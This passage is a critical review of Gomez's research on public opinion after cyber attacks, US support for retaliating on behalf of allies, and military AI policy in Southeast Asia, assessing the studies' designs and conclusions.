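A shift towards more extreme answers when people are surveyed twice is better evidence of the influence of prior beliefs than a single survey can provide. People who give extreme answers the first time tend to give more moderate ones the second time by chance alone, so a shift in the opposite direction is harder to dismiss as chance.

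Dor and colleagues attribute the shift to motivated reasoning, but people may instead have drawn different, sensible lessons from the same facts. Those worried about cyber attacks could have concluded that hackers can get into a hospital, while others concluded that they can do so without causing a disaster. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to know whether people were trying to protect their beliefs or simply using them to interpret the attack.

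### Should governments disclose more?

Gomez advises governments to speak early after an attack. In the interview he recommended telling the public, "within reason", what happened, what the consequences were and how it affects them. In their Council on Foreign Relations article, he and Shandler acknowledge that officials may be reluctant because investigations are uncertain and naming a culprit has political consequences, but they think the benefits of openness outweigh these problems. Shandler repeated the argument to Georgia Tech (2024), saying that a lack of information is what frightens people.

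Shandler and Gomez's main evidence comes from Düsseldorf. They asked the respondents who knew about the attack four further questions, including where the hospital was and how the incident ended. Dread reduced confidence among people who knew few details, but had no statistically significant effect among those who knew many. The researchers concluded that learning about the limited scope of an attack calms people and restores their trust.

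That conclusion goes too far. Like the 2018 comparison of computing students with non-experts, it relies on a significant result in one group and a non-significant one in the other. Only 15% of the people who knew about the attack, roughly 50 respondents, could answer everything. They had also informed themselves, and people who follow the details of the news may be calmer or more confident to begin with. When Shandler and Gomez tested knowledge of the details on its own, it had no significant effect on confidence.

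The Israeli study gives another reason for doubt. If people interpret an attack to fit what they already believe, a government statement may reassure those who were not very worried but do little for those who were. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Understanding public reactions to cybersecurity incidents* also argues that the public is likely to go on misjudging these risks even when experts agree about them, because most people have no direct experience of a serious incident.

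None of this makes secrecy a better policy. People may have a right to know about an attack whether or not the information calms them. But an experiment that randomly gave some people a full official account and others a vague one would test the advice much better.

It would also need to measure anger. Shandler and Gomez suggested in 2022 that governments might do better to encourage public anger than let dread spread, since anger increased confidence. They also cited research linking anger to support for retaliation, so encouraging it is a risky way to maintain trust, especially if investigators are still unsure who was responsible. Jardine, Porter and Shandler (2024), in *Cyberattacks and public opinion*, asked 2,025 Americans to choose between hypothetical cases to estimate how sure investigators must be before people will support economic, diplomatic or military action.

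## Alliances and artificial intelligence: research from Singapore

Gomez's surveys with Shandler asked people about cyber attacks on their own country. In another project, he and Gregory Winger, a political scientist now at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, study how people respond when the victim is an ally. They began before Gomez left Zurich and ran one of their experiments in December 2022, a year before he arrived in Singapore. Since the move, he has also written about artificial intelligence (AI), especially how Southeast Asian governments use it.

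### Would Americans retaliate for an ally?

The United States has seven collective defence agreements that oblige it to help its allies if someone attacks them. NATO and the US-Japan alliance have stated that these obligations can cover cyber attacks. A president may still hesitate to use force for an ally without public support. Most earlier experiments, however, had covered only attacks on the participants' own country. The political scientists Lindsey Guenther and Paul Musgrave had studied American reactions to Russian cyber attacks on a NATO member, and Gomez and Winger added an Asian case.

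They recruited a representative sample of 1,424 Americans for a vignette survey experiment about a destructive cyber operation against an ally. They varied three details, which produced eight versions of the scenario (a 2×2×2 design):

- The attacker and victim were either Russia and Britain or China and Japan.
- Half the participants read that the United States and the victim had committed themselves to each other's defence.
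- Half read that more than a hundred of the victim's citizens had died.

Participants then rated their support for a retaliatory cyber attack and for a conventional military operation, each on a six-point scale. Gomez and Winger warned them in the questions that the aggressor might strike back at American infrastructure or military interests, because people tend to overlook such risks in hypothetical scenarios. They also tested participants' knowledge of cybersecurity.

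| | Cyber retaliation | Conventional retaliation |
|---|---|---|
| Average support | 3.37 | 3.26 |
| Reminder of the defence commitment | Raised support | No significant effect |
| Russia and Britain rather than China and Japan | Raised support | No significant effect |
| More than a hundred deaths | No significant effect | No significant effect |
| Extra effect of the reminder per point of cyber knowledge | +0.792 | +0.612 |
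| Extra effect of the deaths per point of cyber knowledge | −0.738 | Not significant |

*International Alliances in Cyber Conflict* (Winger and Gomez, 2025), the summary of a talk by Winger, describes "robust support" for assisting allies after a cyber attack. But if the scale for these averages ran from 1 to 6, its midpoint was 3.5, and the average participant leaned slightly against both kinds of retaliation. Americans may be more supportive of other kinds of help, such as repairing an ally's networks, but these questions covered only retaliation.

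The reminder raised support for cyber retaliation even though Britain and Japan are prominent allies and many participants who did not receive it must have known that already. Average support for cyber and conventional retaliation differed by just 0.11 points, and among people who knew more about cybersecurity the reminder also raised support for a conventional response. Gomez and Winger's conclusion that people want to answer a cyber attack only by cyber means is therefore too strong.

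### Which ally, and which attacker?

Participants were more willing to retaliate against Russia for an attack on Britain than against China for an attack on Japan. Gomez and Winger offer several possible reasons: the war in Ukraine, affinity for Britain, or a greater readiness to engage in cyber conflict with Russia than with China. They cannot tell which reasons apply because they changed the attacker and the victim together. Adding a Russian attack on Japan and a Chinese attack on Britain would have separated the effects of attacker and victim, although participants might have found the Russian attack on Japan odd.

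The survey took place in the first year of Russia's full-scale war in Ukraine, when Americans were prioritizing European security. The gap between the two scenarios might be smaller, or even reversed, in a survey taken during a crisis over Taiwan.

The deaths had no significant overall effect, contrary to what Gomez and Winger expected. Guenther and Musgrave had found that casualties increased support for helping a NATO ally, and other researchers had found strong reactions when the dead were participants' compatriots. Gomez and Winger suggest that people may care less about casualties in a partner country, but they did not include an attack on the United States for comparison.

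### What expertise changed

In their 2018 experiments, Gomez and Villar analysed experts and non-experts separately, which left the effect of domain expertise uncertain. Here Gomez and Winger used a design much better suited to measuring that effect. They analysed everyone together and tested whether the effect of each detail depended on a person's knowledge.

People who knew more about cybersecurity responded more strongly to the reminder of the defence commitment, and they did not distinguish between the European and Asian scenarios. The +0.792 in the table is the increase in the reminder's effect for a full point of knowledge. Knowledge scores appear to run from 0 to 1, with an average of 0.29 and a standard deviation of 0.24. For two people one standard deviation apart, the reminder's effect differs by about 0.19 points (0.24 × 0.792) on the six-point scale.

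When the attack killed people, knowledge had the opposite effect and made participants less supportive of cyber retaliation. Well-informed participants may have worried more about the risks of responding to such a serious attack, or they may have found the scenario hard to believe because deadly cyber attacks are rare. Gomez and Winger say they cannot tell from their study design which explanation is right.

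They expect officials to resemble their most knowledgeable participants and therefore to support cyber commitments to allies. But the two effects of knowledge nearly cancel out when an attack is deadly, which is when an ally would most want help. Unlike well-informed members of the public, officials also have classified information and answer for the consequences.

Gomez and Winger recommend teaching the public more about cybersecurity, partly to make people accept cyber defence as a normal duty to allies. Because they measured what people knew rather than teaching a randomly chosen group, they cannot show that teaching people would have this effect. People who already follow cybersecurity may have other reasons for taking alliances seriously.

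### Partners without a treaty

In Asia, the United States increasingly relies on security partners it has not formally promised to defend. Gomez and Winger had predicted that Americans would be more reluctant to support these partners than treaty allies. They examined the distinction with Lauren Sukin, a specialist in US foreign policy at the University of Oxford.

In *Allies and partners*, Gomez, Winger and Sukin (2025) started from the premise that the difference between an ally and a partner may be barely noticeable in peacetime but become acute in a crisis. They asked a representative sample of 2,021 US citizens how they would respond to Chinese aggression against a state in the region. The target's relationship with the United States influenced how much support it received, but participants were averse to retaliating against China regardless of that relationship.

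This result helps explain the weaker response to the attack on Japan in the earlier experiment, which could reflect reluctance to confront China rather than a lack of sympathy for Japan. The result also suggests that a treaty may secure some public support for a country but not for the measure its government most wants, which is a serious problem for deterrence if China's leaders know it.

In *Washington's Ironclad Commitments Are Rusting in the Indo-Pacific*, a policy article for the security website War on the Rocks, Winger, Gomez and Sukin (2025) argued that the Trump administration's reassuring statements to Asian allies had concealed damage to the institutions behind the alliances. Many ambassadorships were vacant, and staff cuts at the State Department and the Department of Defense had removed people with experience of the region. They also pointed to weapons shortages. During the conflict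 with Iran in June 2025, the United States moved missile defence teams from South Korea to the Persian Gulf, which led South Koreans to question the value of the alliance.

Their main proposals are for Congress, which in 2023 barred presidents from leaving NATO without congressional support. They want it to extend the same protection to the treaties with South Korea, Japan, Australia and the Philippines. They suggest Congress could also restore a 2019 measure against withdrawing troops from South Korea, and let allies spend American military aid on equipment made outside the United States. They also recommend that individual US states expand a programme that pairs their National Guard forces with foreign militaries.

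Most of this advice rests on an interpretation of how alliances work, not on the surveys, which measured only public opinion. A law against leaving a treaty also would not oblige a president to fight under it. The advice closest to the survey research is that members of Congress should defend alliances as firmly in their home districts as they do in Tokyo or Taipei, because Winger and colleagues worry that isolationism could affect how Americans react to a Chinese attack. In the 2022 experiment, a brief reminder of a commitment raised support for cyber retaliation, which is modestly encouraging. The experiment does not show whether the effect would last if other politicians publicly argued the opposite.

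### Countries caught up in someone else's conflict

An ally can also be involved in a cyber conflict without being the victim, since an attacker may route an operation through servers in a country that has no part in the dispute. Gomez and Winger (2025), in *Third-party countries in cyber conflict*, tested how the British and Canadian publics would react to learning later that this had happened in their country.

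Participants disliked these operations, but less so if their government had authorised the operation beforehand or if an ally was involved. In those cases, they were more likely to think it served their national interest and less likely to fear the consequences. This gives governments a reason to ask before using an ally's networks. But asking means telling more people about an operation that depends on secrecy, and the experiment covered only the political damage if the operation is discovered.

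Britain and Canada are both close American allies, so the results may not apply to countries that try to avoid taking sides. Gomez has also worked on this gap as an editor of a journal issue on cyber conflict in the Indo-Pacific. The issue seems to be connected to a two-day workshop at the Lee Kuan Yew School. The workshop's organisers asked the authors to revise their papers for a special issue. Rice, who took part, describes the workshop in *Reflections on Cybersecurity and Geopolitics from Singapore*. The workshop papers covered China's role in the region, possible cyber scenarios in Taiwan, and censorship and surveillance in India, Pakistan and Bangladesh.

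According to Rice, the discussion kept returning to why Indo-Pacific governments stay silent about cyber attacks, including many that speakers thought might have come from China. This silence complicates the alliance surveys, in which Gomez and Winger told participants who the attacker was. A real ally might refuse to name China or even to admit that an attack had happened, which would leave Americans with little to react to. Silence also conflicts with Gomez's advice that governments should inform their publics early, which may be harder to follow in Southeast Asia than in Germany because of economic dependence on China.

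### AI as a tool

In his interview with E-International Relations, Gomez described both AI and cyberspace as tools whose value depends on how people see them. He also warned young scholars against the hype that a new technology "revolutionizes" everything.

In *Strategic Choices for Middle Powers in Developing AI Capabilities* (2025), Gomez, Jassie Cheng and Byron Chong use Singapore to discuss three strategies for middle powers: collaboration, contribution and diversification.

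A single case can show that a middle power is able to pursue a strategy, but to show that the strategy worked, researchers also need some idea of what would have happened without it, for instance from a similar country that chose differently. Singapore is a particularly favourable case because it is rich and technically advanced, whereas Gomez says a lack of computing and data expertise holds back much of Southeast Asia. Indonesia or the Philippines would be a harder test.

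### Military AI in Southeast Asia

Gomez discusses that shortage in a guest column on military AI for the Centre on Asia and Globalisation's *ASEAN Bulletin Issue 5* (2025). Members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) typically spend about 2–3% of their national income on defence and have to weigh new weapons against other needs. The Philippines and Indonesia have nonetheless signalled interest in autonomous weapon systems. In 2024, Singapore presented an AI decision support system for commanders at a military exercise.

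He sees why these systems appeal to governments. They do not get tired or frightened, they keep their operators further from danger, and they may reduce bias. For example, a program that applied Bayes' rule would avoid the primacy effect Gomez found in his 2019 experiment, but an official would still have to decide whether to believe its answer.

Gomez warns that confidence in military AI may be misplaced and could make the region less stable. Some of the risks come from the technology and how governments obtain it. The Chinese company DeepSeek's success showed that more developers can enter the field, but armed forces still need expertise and data. They can buy commercial products instead, though the makers may have designed these for different purposes. Systems from several suppliers may also behave unpredictably when they interact with one another or with people.

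Other risks lie in the organisations that adopt AI. Departments may resist a system that threatens their interests or does not suit their habits. Gomez expects some operators to distrust the machine's recommendations and others, used to AI in daily life, to accept them too readily. He does not say which is more likely, and training that builds trust could make over-reliance worse. He also worries that policymakers who face an uncertain world and know little about the technology will become overconfident and choose bad policies, especially amid so many exaggerated claims about AI.

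The column presents no new data, and its account of policymakers extends his cyber research to a technology he did not test there. Its warning about unpredictable systems is also somewhat at odds with his view of technologies as tools. If two autonomous weapons react to each other in ways nobody intended, the outcome depends on their design as well as on how people see them.

Gomez wants ASEAN to set clear guidelines, because its existing guide to AI governance and ethics does not directly address defence. He takes some encouragement from the region's defence ministers, who in 2025 acknowledged AI's risks as well as its potential, and from Southeast Asian states' participation in international summits on responsible military AI. He expects governments to keep adding AI to their armed forces, but argues that competition does not justify a "race to the bottom".
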